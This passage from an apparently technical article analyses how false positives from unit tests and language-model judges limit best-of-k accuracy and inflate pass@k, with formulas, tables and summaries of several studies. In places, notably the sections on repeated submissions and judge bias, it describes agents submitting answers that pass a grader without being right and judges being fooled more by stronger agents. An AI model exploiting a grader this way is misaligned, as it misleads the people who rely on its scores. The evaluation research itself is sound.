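The false passes were also worse code in ways the tests didn't measure. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to follow conventions for naming, comments and line length. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these conventions less often than correct programs did.

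### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but it's often worse for a user, who may put a program with a hidden bug into service. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 for each correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each false pass, and zero for an exercise with no accepted program. For each model they took 200 programs per HumanEval exercise, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts.

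When a false pass carried no penalty, more attempts either helped or made no difference. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts at all.

Best-of-k accuracy stops rising because late passes are less trustworthy than early ones when tasks differ in difficulty. Most of these exercises were either easy or hard for a given model, so after a few attempts mostly hard ones remained.

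Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, easy and hard, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The grader accepts every successful attempt and a quarter of failed ones.

On an easy task, the grader accepts 90.25% of attempts, and 96.4% of those it accepts are right. On a hard task, it accepts 34.75%, and only 37.4% of those are right. The chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two, so later accepted attempts are less likely to be right. An accepted attempt is right 84% of the time if it is the first, 58% if it is the second and 42% if it is the third.

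The last three columns give the average reward when a wrong answer costs 0.7, 1 or 2:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Cost 0.7 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.482 | 0.449 | **0.339** |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.524 | **0.472** | 0.301 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | **0.525** | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 68.8% | 23.6% | 7.6% | 0.522 | 0.452 | 0.215 |
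| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.518 | 0.434 | 0.154 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 0.518 | 0.432 | 0.149 |

At ten attempts, true pass@k is 89.6% and judged pass@k is 99.4%, and both approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. But the returned answer is right at most 71.6% of the time, so unlimited resampling adds less than 16 percentage points to single-attempt accuracy.

The best limit on attempts falls from three to two to one as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Another attempt is worth making as long as the penalty is below the ratio of right to wrong answers that the attempt adds. That ratio is 5.1 for the first attempt, 1.4 for the second and 0.72 for the third, and then falls towards 0.60. If the penalty is above 5.1, the agent shouldn't try at all. If it is below about 0.60, there is no best limit, because every additional attempt helps a little. The finding that a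 few attempts are best therefore depends on the penalty being fairly high.

(The formula printed in the paper appears to calculate the chance of reaching attempt k from the updated probabilities that a task is easy or hard. The table uses the original 58% and 42%, which is what that chance requires. The choice changes the size of each step but not its sign, so the best limits are the same either way.)

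Stroebl and colleagues list several limitations of their results. They tested only short coding tasks, with tests written by people, and their grader almost never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a language model might also produce false negatives. They didn't examine whether the models had seen the exercises in training, and they offer no evidence on how much harm a false pass does in real deployment. They also couldn't explain why false passes increased quickly with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best limits on attempts were much higher when wrong answers did little harm.

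### What later experiments found

Stroebl and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, when the models they had tested were already too outdated for serious programming. The comparisons between those models are now only of historical interest, but the accuracy ceiling follows from the arithmetic, and later work has tested it with other models and graders.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models as both solvers and graders, in all 144 pairings. The solver answered each question until the grader accepted an answer, up to ten times. They predicted that accuracy would improve by the grader's precision minus the solver's accuracy, which is the gain unlimited resampling should give. The prediction matched the measured improvements more closely with ten attempts than with three, as it should if accuracy is approaching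 a ceiling.

A correlation of this kind shows which pairs improve most without confirming that the predicted level is right. Precision calculated over a whole set of questions gives extra weight to easy ones, because they produce more accepted answers. In the two-difficulty example, 83.5% of accepted attempts are right, but unlimited resampling reaches only 71.6% accuracy. As with judged pass@k, testers must calculate the ceiling for each task and then average.

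Lu and colleagues also compared graders across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from grading their own answers and most from a grader from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better grader of its own answers.

Iyengar calculated the false-positive rate f from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. It rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The original finding concerned the false discovery rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which can fall as ability rises. Suppose the weak model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 85%. With those values of f, the false discovery rate is 12% for the weak model and 5% for the strong one.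 The strong model's rate is lower because it fails far less often, even though a larger share of its failures pass the tests.

For graders that give scores, the effect seems to depend mostly on where the pass mark is set. With a fixed mark, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar reset the mark so that right answers from both Llama models passed equally often, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

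Iyengar also checked how well the formula forecasts success at large budgets from a small sample of attempts. With simulated grading errors, the formula was off by 1.9 percentage points on average over budgets of up to 8,192 attempts, while a curve that extended the early trend was off by 7.6. This test favored the formula because the simulated errors were designed to satisfy its assumptions. With real unit tests on CodeContests, the formula was off by 2.1 points and the extended curve by 2.8, a much smaller advantage.

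### Flipping a grader's verdicts on purpose

The experiments above used each grader unaltered. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, instead started with an exact grader and reversed a set share of its verdicts at random. A small model with one billion parameters first answered 512 grade-school mathematics questions 32 times each. After reversing the verdicts, Hou picked one answer per question from that same pool.

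| Share of verdicts reversed | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and using a grader with 50% accuracy did not improve on that, as expected. Taking the most common of the 32 answers, without a grader, gave 45.5% accuracy, far better than using a grader with 70% accuracy.

The formula explains the pattern only if questions differ in difficulty. If every question had the same 20.9% success rate, the ceiling would be 70% with 10% of verdicts reversed and 38% with 30% reversed. The measured figures are well below both. The model failed all 32 attempts on 23% of the questions, and on those the grader could only pick a wrong answer or nothing.

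The model was tiny, the questions were easy by current standards, and the grading errors were random. A real grader's errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of answer, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a grader with a measured error rate of 10%.

Hou found that wrong verdicts hurt training much less than they hurt best-of-k selection. With 10% of verdicts reversed, selection kept 57% of the improvement that an exact grader would have given. Reinforcement learning rewarded by the same verdicts kept 91% in one run and 106% in another. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, while selection relies on the verdicts for one question at a time.

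Errors that favour particular wrong answers may not cancel in this way. Stroebl and colleagues suspected that false passes would spoil training data selected by repeated sampling, and Rao and colleagues have some evidence that they do. They collected training examples for Llama-3.1-8B by sampling each mathematics problem either 2 or 16 times. Sixteen attempts gave three times as many examples, but the trained model averaged 20.7% on five benchmarks, against 21.7% with two attempts. The difference is small, and Rao and colleagues think it also arises because a solution that turns up once in sixteen attempts is unlike what the model normally writes, so learning it takes a larger and less stable change.

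### A judge can look good and still choose badly

Teams usually check that a judge's scores agree with a trusted reference before using it for best-of-k. This can be misleading because the check normally covers many prompts, while in best-of-k the judge has to choose between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But when GPT-5 chose the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

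Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones. A judge whose scores reflect this difference will agree with the reference, even if it can't rank answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the judge's correlation with the reference was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

When the judge compared two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement on 7,000 pairs, up from 21%. About 500 of those pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which made the task easier. The gain was also inconsistent when the judge chose among four answers. The reference scores came with the dataset, so they are more a standard for comparison than a record of which answers were right.

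Iyengar's data on software patches show a milder version of the same problem, with unit tests determining which patches were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect patch from the whole set, the grader scored the correct one higher 79% of the time. This fell to 75% when both patches were for the same bug.

### When the grader steers the search

Some systems use the grader earlier, to score half-finished solutions and decide which to continue. Its mistakes then affect which answers the system produces as well as which one it returns.

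*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. At each step of a solution, the model wrote several possible continuations, and a trained grader kept the most promising ones. The paper compared this search with plain sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right, so neither method had to pick a final answer.

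On grade-school mathematics with one type of grader, guided search led plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced a single finished solution. Plain sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, guided search ended up 20 to 30 points behind.

As the number of solutions rose from 1 to 32, guided search fell further behind on the hardest MATH problems, where search should be most useful, than on the easiest. With a grader trained to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, it went from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 behind on the hardest level, and from 11.6 ahead to 3.1 behind on the easiest.

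Yu and colleagues traced most of the failed searches to the grader. In 77% to 89% of them, at least one partial solution at some step could still have led to the right answer, but the grader discarded every such solution. They counted a partial solution as viable if any of 4 or 16 trial continuations reached the right answer. This test is generous because a very unpromising start can succeed by luck, so the true share of failures caused by the grader could be lower. Even so, a perfect grader at the end can't fix these searches, because the right answers are no longer among the candidates. Plain sampling keeps every attempt, so its true pass@k can't fall as k grows.

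### Would a better grader remove the ceiling?

An obvious reply to all this is that graders will improve. Better graders do raise the ceiling, and they can raise it so far that it stops mattering. But as long as f is above zero, some ceiling remains. Here it is for a hard task, which the agent completes on 1% of attempts, with a grader that recognises 90% of successes:

| False-positive rate f | Ceiling |
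|---|---|
| 5% | 15.4% |
| 0.5% | 64.5% |
| 0.05% | 94.8% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 100% |

The last three rows are nearly the same in practice. To return a right answer 90% of the time, the agent needs 313 attempts with f at 0.05%, 259 with f at 0.005% and 255 with no false positives. Once f is that far below the agent's success rate, the cost of the attempts limits accuracy more than false positives do.

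Harder tasks undo this improvement, though. If the agent succeeds on 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, a grader with f at 0.05% has a ceiling of 64%, about the same as a grader with f at 0.5% had when the agent succeeded on 1%. The ceiling stays the same only if f falls in proportion to the agent's success rate.

If the grader has no false positives, the ceiling on best-of-k accuracy is 100%, no matter how many successes the grader misses, as long as it sometimes accepts one. But even a proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given, which may differ slightly from the intended problem.

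Unit tests can grade most tasks almost perfectly and still limit best-of-k accuracy to a low ceiling on a few. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems against both the public tests and the full set. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. With a grader like this, fixing the tests for those few problems would raise the ceiling more than small improvements everywhere else.

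## When errors are not independent across attempts

The false-pass floor, 1 − (1−f)^k, assumes that the judge wrongly passes each failed attempt independently and with the same probability f. In practice, f varies by task and agent, and a judge that wrongly passes one failed attempt will often pass similar ones.

### Errors concentrated on a few tasks

Take a benchmark of tasks that the agent can never do, and a grader that accepts 5% of failed attempts on average. The floor depends on how those errors are spread over the tasks:

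| False-positive rate f | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5.0% | 9.8% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 5.0% | 9.5% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| 50% on a tenth of tasks, 0 on the rest | 5.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a twentieth of tasks, 0 on the rest | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A second false pass on the same task adds nothing to pass@k, so errors concentrated on a few tasks raise the score less than the same number spread across many. The floor can never exceed the share of tasks on which f is above zero. Because 1 − (1−f)^k is concave in f, its average over tasks is at most its value at the average f, so the simple formula gives an upper limit on the floor when f varies across tasks.

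All four graders have the same error rate, so they look the same with one attempt per task. With two attempts, the grader accepts both failures on 0.25% of tasks in the first row, 0.5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and 5% in the last. Unit tests whose errors fall on a few problems, as they did with the public tests for CodeContests, can be close to the bottom of the table.

The effect of false positives also depends on which tasks they occur on. Suppose the agent completes half the tasks on 50% of attempts and can never complete the others, and the grader recognises every success. If the false positive rate f is 5% on all tasks, false positives add 20.1 points to pass@10. If f is 10% on the impossible tasks and zero on the others, they add 32.6 points. If f is 10% on the possible tasks and zero on the impossible ones, they add less than a tenth of a point, because the agent almost always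 completes a possible task at least once in ten attempts anyway.

### Why a late pass is more likely to be false

After several attempts, mostly hard tasks are still waiting for a pass, and Bayes' rule shows how much this raises the share of false ones. A task whose attempts pass with probability s gets its first pass on attempt N with probability (1−s)^(N−1) × s. The probability that it does so with a failed attempt is (1−s)^(N−1) × f(1−p). Among all first passes on attempt N, the false share is therefore

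average of (1−s)^(N−1) f(1−p), divided by average of (1−s)^(N−1) s

with both averages taken over the tasks. The factor (1−s)^(N−1) shrinks quickly for tasks the agent often completes and slowly for those it can't do, so the impossible tasks carry more weight as N grows.

For the half-possible benchmark above, with f at 5% everywhere:

| First pass on attempt | Share of all tasks | Share of these passes that are false |
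|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 98.1% |

A tester rarely knows how difficulty is distributed. Rao and colleagues assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand and that the grader recognises all successes. They prove that, after one pass in N attempts, the expected false share always rises with N. Working out their integral gives a simple result:

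expected false share = Nf / (1 + Nf)

If f is 5%, the chance that a single pass is a false positive is 9% when it comes from two attempts, 29% from eight and 50% from twenty. Treating 1/N as the exact pass rate would raise the last two figures to 37% and 100%. They are lower here because an agent that passes once in twenty attempts could still be fairly capable.

The formula fits their measurements surprisingly well. With f at 16% and N at the middle of each range, it predicts that 24% of passes are false after two attempts, 36% after three or four, and 51% after five to eight. Human experts found 28%, 35% and 49%. When two language models re-checked the solutions, the share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, but it was far lower, at 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4% with one model and 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6% with the other. A tester who used either model to audit late passes would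 have seen the trend but badly underestimated the share of false passes.

Late passes are suspicious only if the grader's errors vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose instead that the grader accepts everything on 5% of the tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest. The false share of first-attempt passes is still 13.0%, but every first pass on a later attempt is genuine, because the grader has already passed those 5% on the first attempt. Rao and colleagues couldn't have seen errors of this kind because they counted only problems on which the verifier had rejected at least one solution.

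### Randomness in the agent and randomness in the judge

Two attempts at a task can get different verdicts because the agent did something different or because the judge assessed the same work differently. Either kind of randomness alone makes false positives compound.

Suppose an agent fails an impossible task ten times. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each failure, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40.1%, even if the agent submits the same wrong work every time. If the judge always gives the same work the same verdict, that chance depends on how many different failures the agent produces. When each distinct failure has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance is 40.1% for ten distinct failures, 14.3% for three, and 5% for one.

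In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, nearly all the randomness came from the model being graded. They replaced the correct answer with 0 for 20% of their training problems, so that the answer check would accept a wrong solution ending in 0. The model hit a corrupted answer in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with 16. If every attempt had the same independent chance of a hit, 4.3% after two attempts would imply 29.6% after 16, which is very close to the observed rate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two set-ups also trained the model on different data.

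Re-grading the same work isolates the judge's own randomness. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three language models judge the same software patches twice, some time apart. The two verdicts agreed 92.4% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 90.5% for GPT-6 Sol and 88.5% for GPT-5 mini. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, 0.80 and 0.69 respectively. If the two verdicts differed only by chance, 20% to 31% of the variation in a judge's verdicts was its own noise, and the rest came from the patches. Changes by the companies that host the models could also account for some of the disagreement.

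### Asking the judge again

If a judge's errors are mostly noise, a tester can ask it several times and accept an attempt only if every answer is yes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what this achieves. With m checks that err independently, the odds that an accepted attempt is wrong are

(1−p)/p × (f/t)^m

Each extra check multiplies these odds by f/t, so they fall geometrically as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures. But the judge also rejects more successes, since the true-positive rate falls from t to t^m.

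The gain depends on errors being independent across checks. The table uses a judge with t = 90% and f = 5%. In the "shared" columns, 4% of failures pass every check, and the other 96% pass each check independently about 1% of the time, so f is still 5% for a single check. In all columns, checks on successes err independently. The floors are for impossible tasks, and the wrong shares are for an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts.

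| Checks that must all accept | Successes recognised | Floor at k = 10, independent | Floor at k = 10, shared | Accepted attempts that are wrong, independent | Accepted attempts that are wrong, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 2.5% | 33.6% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 33.5% | 0.2% | 33.1% |

When mistakes are shared, the second check removes most of the noise, while the third removes almost none and rejects more successes. A fourth would raise the wrong share to 35.4%, which is worse than with a single check.

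Experiments with repeated judging look more like the shared columns. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. The model scored the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.4% of the time when they averaged sixteen. If its mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of fifteen evaluations would have been right about 98% of the time. Their method also averages over the probabilities of all the scores the model might give, which removes some noise before any repetition. Combining three separate criteria helped slightly more than repeating the same evaluation. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

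### When a majority vote makes things worse

A tester can also take the majority verdict of several judges. If a randomly chosen judge accepts a particular wrong answer on 75% of calls, a large enough panel will accept it almost every time. If the acceptance rate is below half, a large enough panel will almost always reject it. Voting therefore makes false positives more common on wrong answers that judges accept more than half the time.

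Iyengar derives when this lowers the ceiling on best-of-k accuracy. Let F_m and T_m be the false-positive and true-positive rates of a majority of m calls. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_m / F_1 > T_m / T_1

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers fool 75% of calls and the other 40% fool 5% of calls, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a very large panel accepts 60%. If one call and a panel both accept 90% of right answers, and 40% of answers are right, the ceiling falls from 56.1% to 50.0%. But if each call accepts any right answer with 60% probability, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%, even though the panel accepts more wrong answers too.

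Both outcomes occur in practice. Iyengar compared a single judge call with a majority vote of nine calls, picking the judge for each call at random from eight language models. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and the accuracy of the returned answers changed by at most 0.3 points. The judges shared too many mistakes for voting to help. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

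On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates gave gains of 3.7 and 10.0 points, because it did not account for how those rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar used each question's own error rates instead, the forecast was within 0.2 points of the actual gains.

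### One judge, many agents

Besides the task and the judge, f depends on the agent, because different agents fail in different ways. Li studied this with 35 public entries to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line, and most differed in the model behind it. Each entry had one patch for each of 250 reported bugs. Li's three judges saw the bug report and the patch, but not the results of the repository's tests, which Li used as the reference.

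| Judge | Median f | Range of f across agents | Median share of successes missed | Rank correlation between f and agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

These are very high error rates for recent judges. Even at GPT-6 Sol's median, independent errors would put the floor at 92% after five attempts. But Li had only one patch per agent for each bug, so the data don't show how often the judge would wrongly accept another patch from the same agent.

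The correlations in the last column compare agents' failures on the same bugs, so they don't arise only because strong and weak agents fail at different tasks. On the same bugs, the judges accepted failures from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the other half. They also recognised more of the stronger agents' successes, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agents were stronger.

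Li then repeated the analysis with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same bugs, and the correlation averaged 0.94 across the three judges. In AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent attempts labelled by experts, all 15 automatic graders were more lenient towards failures by the strongest of four agents and stricter towards failures by the weakest. These results don't prove that greater ability causes the leniency, since the agents also differ in other ways.

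Persuasive messages from stronger agents can't explain the original pattern, because the judges in the main experiment saw only code. When Li added the agent's closing message to what the judge saw, the acceptance rate of failed patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The tests may also have been wrong and the judges right. Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of patches to review, along with the maintainers' fixes. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that at least two judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average false-positive rates by only 2 to 4 points and hardly changed the link with ability. However, no person had checked the patches, and GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges.

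The link between f and task difficulty was less consistent. On SWE-bench, all three judges were more lenient on hard bugs. Their acceptance rate for failed patches fell by 38 to 48 percentage points as the share of other agents that had fixed the bug rose from none to all. Adjusting for differences between agents and repositories roughly halved this drop. This is the harmful direction for pass@k, because false passes are concentrated on tasks where the k attempts are least likely to include a real success that would earn the pass anyway. The direction was reversed on AgentRewardBench, where the language-model judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had completed and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had. A tester can't assume either direction on a new benchmark.

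### Error rates carried over from an older version

A developer who has measured a judge's error rates on one version of an agent might use them to correct the judged score of the next version. The usual correction subtracts f from the share of attempts accepted and divides the result by t − f. Li tried this correction on 20 pairs of successive versions with each of the three judges.

Correcting with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of the 60 cases. The judged difference between two versions was off by 3.8 points on average without correction and by 19.5 points with it. The judges' median values of t − f on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so if a change in the judge's error rates between versions raises the share of attempts it accepts by 5 points, the corrected score is wrong by roughly 13 to 26 points.

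Some of this is ordinary sampling noise, which the division also magnifies. In simulations where the judge treated all agents alike, the correction still increased the error 1.7 times on average, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was less affected. It stopped returning verdicts before the end, but on the patches that all four judges assessed, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

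Leaving the scores uncorrected is also risky. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests didn't confirm. For example, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reconfigured, its bug-fix rate fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher.

An agent's habits can also reverse a comparison. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o when graded on the final state of the database, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The shop's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check doesn't test for it. Among the conversations that passed the database check but that GPT-6 Sol rejected, it cited the rule in about a third of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's.

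Combining judges helped in the retail and airline tasks because the judges' biases pointed in different directions. When Li required three of four judges to accept, the judged difference between the two agents was within 0.5 points of the true difference in retail and 2.7 points in airline. On SWE-bench, the three judges shared a bias towards stronger agents, and a majority vote was off by 4.3 points, no better than a single judge, which was off by 3.8.

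### Stronger agents fool the judge more often, weaker agents more of the time they pass

Li's finding is compatible with the earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues that false passes make up a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs. Li measures false passes as a share of failures, while Stroebl and colleagues measure them as a share of passes. As with unit tests, a stronger agent can therefore have a higher f even though its passes are more trustworthy.

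This ordering isn't guaranteed, since the odds that a pass is false are (1−p)/p × f/t. In Li's data, the least successful agent fixed 20.0% of the bugs and the most successful fixed 77.6%, so the odds of success were about 14 times as high for the most successful agent. If its f/t were higher by a larger factor, it would have the larger share of false passes as well.

On a task that neither agent can do, the judged score depends only on f. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of a weak agent's failures and 75% of a strong agent's. With independent errors, the weak agent's judged pass@3 would be 66% and the strong agent's 98%. Replacing an agent with a better one can therefore raise the judged score even on tasks that neither can do.

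## Repeated submissions with feedback and attempts that exploit the grader

So far, each attempt has ended in one answer, graded once. Many agent tests instead let the agent submit an answer, learn that it was wrong and try again within the same run. Each submission is another chance for a false pass, so the k in the false-pass floor is the total number of submissions, not the number of runs. For example, ten runs of ten submissions each have the same floor as a hundred single-answer attempts.

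*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this protocol. The agent writes its first answer from the task alone. After each rejection, it receives a feedback message and writes another answer with all earlier answers and messages in view. The run stops at the first acceptance or after K answers, and the score is the share of tasks on which the grader accepted an answer.

With repeated submissions, an agent that solves a task immediately submits once, while one that can't do the task uses all K attempts. The grader therefore has the most chances to err on the tasks where a false pass matters most.

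### What a rejection tells the agent

Feedback also changes what the agent submits next. Yen and colleagues tested five models on 30 tasks each from a benchmark graded against written criteria. Of the criteria the first answer failed, the best later answer met 36.5% when the model wrote fresh, independent answers and 34.4% when it was told only that it had failed. Critiques from a model that couldn't see the criteria did no better, at 36.8%, but critiques from a model that could see them raised the share to 73.8%.

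Feedback from a critic with access to the grading criteria steers the agent towards whatever the grader accepts. This helps the agent improve if the criteria describe good work, but if they leave something out, it can lead the agent to an answer that passes without being right.

Some agents often resubmit the same answer after feedback. On two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised answers were exact copies of the previous one. A test program that rejected an answer will also reject its copy, so these submissions don't raise the floor, but a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts might accept one.

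### What repeated submission added in the UK study

McFadyen and colleagues used this protocol to test six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Programs graded three of the five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). GPT-4o-mini judged the other two, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

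Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the model saw only a message after each submission that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each run was limited to 999 submissions and to between 5 and 30 million tokens (word fragments), depending on the benchmark. Most unsuccessful runs ended much earlier, because a check stopped any run in which the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

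The researchers also reused data from two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises and a simulated attack on a company network, but only to study token budgets. These data brought the number of models to twelve.

A run earned credit if any of its submissions was correct, even without feedback, when the model couldn't know which one that was. This table shows how much the submissions after the first one added:

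| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, some of this effect may come from agents ruling out wrong answers. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could guess its way through the options, but agents can still do this to a lesser extent on other questions with few plausible answers.

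Crediting a run when any of its submissions passes also raises scores above what a user would see. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Ten runs are about a hundred submissions

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that judge errors can't explain the 19-point gain from ten separate runs on Humanity's Last Exam. They say the floor at the judge's measured false-positive rate of 0.05% is an order of magnitude below that gain. This is true for ten attempts, where the floor is 0.5%, but not for a hundred, where it is 4.9%.

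The floor for a hundred applies here because ten runs gave the judge about 104 chances to make a mistake. In the re-scored sample, 228 runs on the exam contained 2,374 submissions, or about 10.4 each. The scores credit all of these submissions, since the single-run average of 41.7% matches the roughly 24% that first submissions achieved plus the 17.3 points that later ones added, averaged over both conditions.

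| Submissions | Equivalent to | Floor if f = 0.05% | Floor if f = 0.26% (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one typical run | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 104 | ten typical runs | 5.1% | 23.7% |
| 999 | one run at the cap | 39.3% | 92.6% |

The floor applies in full only to questions that the models can't answer. After ten runs, 39.4% of questions still had no accepted answer. With 104 submissions per question, false positives can have added at most about 2 points to the ten-run score at the measured rate, and at most about 12 points at the upper limit. Even at the upper limit, 6 or 7 of the 19 points would not come from false positives.

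The conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than the published comparison suggests. To produce the whole gain, false positives would require about 780 submissions per question at the measured rate, but only about 150 at the rate's upper limit. Unsolved questions probably took more submissions than average, but the ten runs shared one token budget, so each was probably shorter than a full run. The gain from repeated submission within a single run is better supported, since ten submissions have a false-positive floor of at most 2.6%.

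Two features of the validation make the error rate less certain. The 2,186 wrong answers came from only 20 questions, so an interval calculated as if they were independent is probably too narrow. The reference labels came from two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the models tested. Their labels matched on 2,370 of 2,373 submissions, but both models could make the same mistake. That risk is lower here than in open-ended grading because grading here only requires comparing each answer with a known one.

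The researchers also argue that errors cluster, which would lower the floor. They cite the fact that 22 of the judge's 23 disagreements with the reference (95.7%) came from three questions. However, all but one of the 23 disagreements were missed successes, so the clustering shows almost nothing about false positives.

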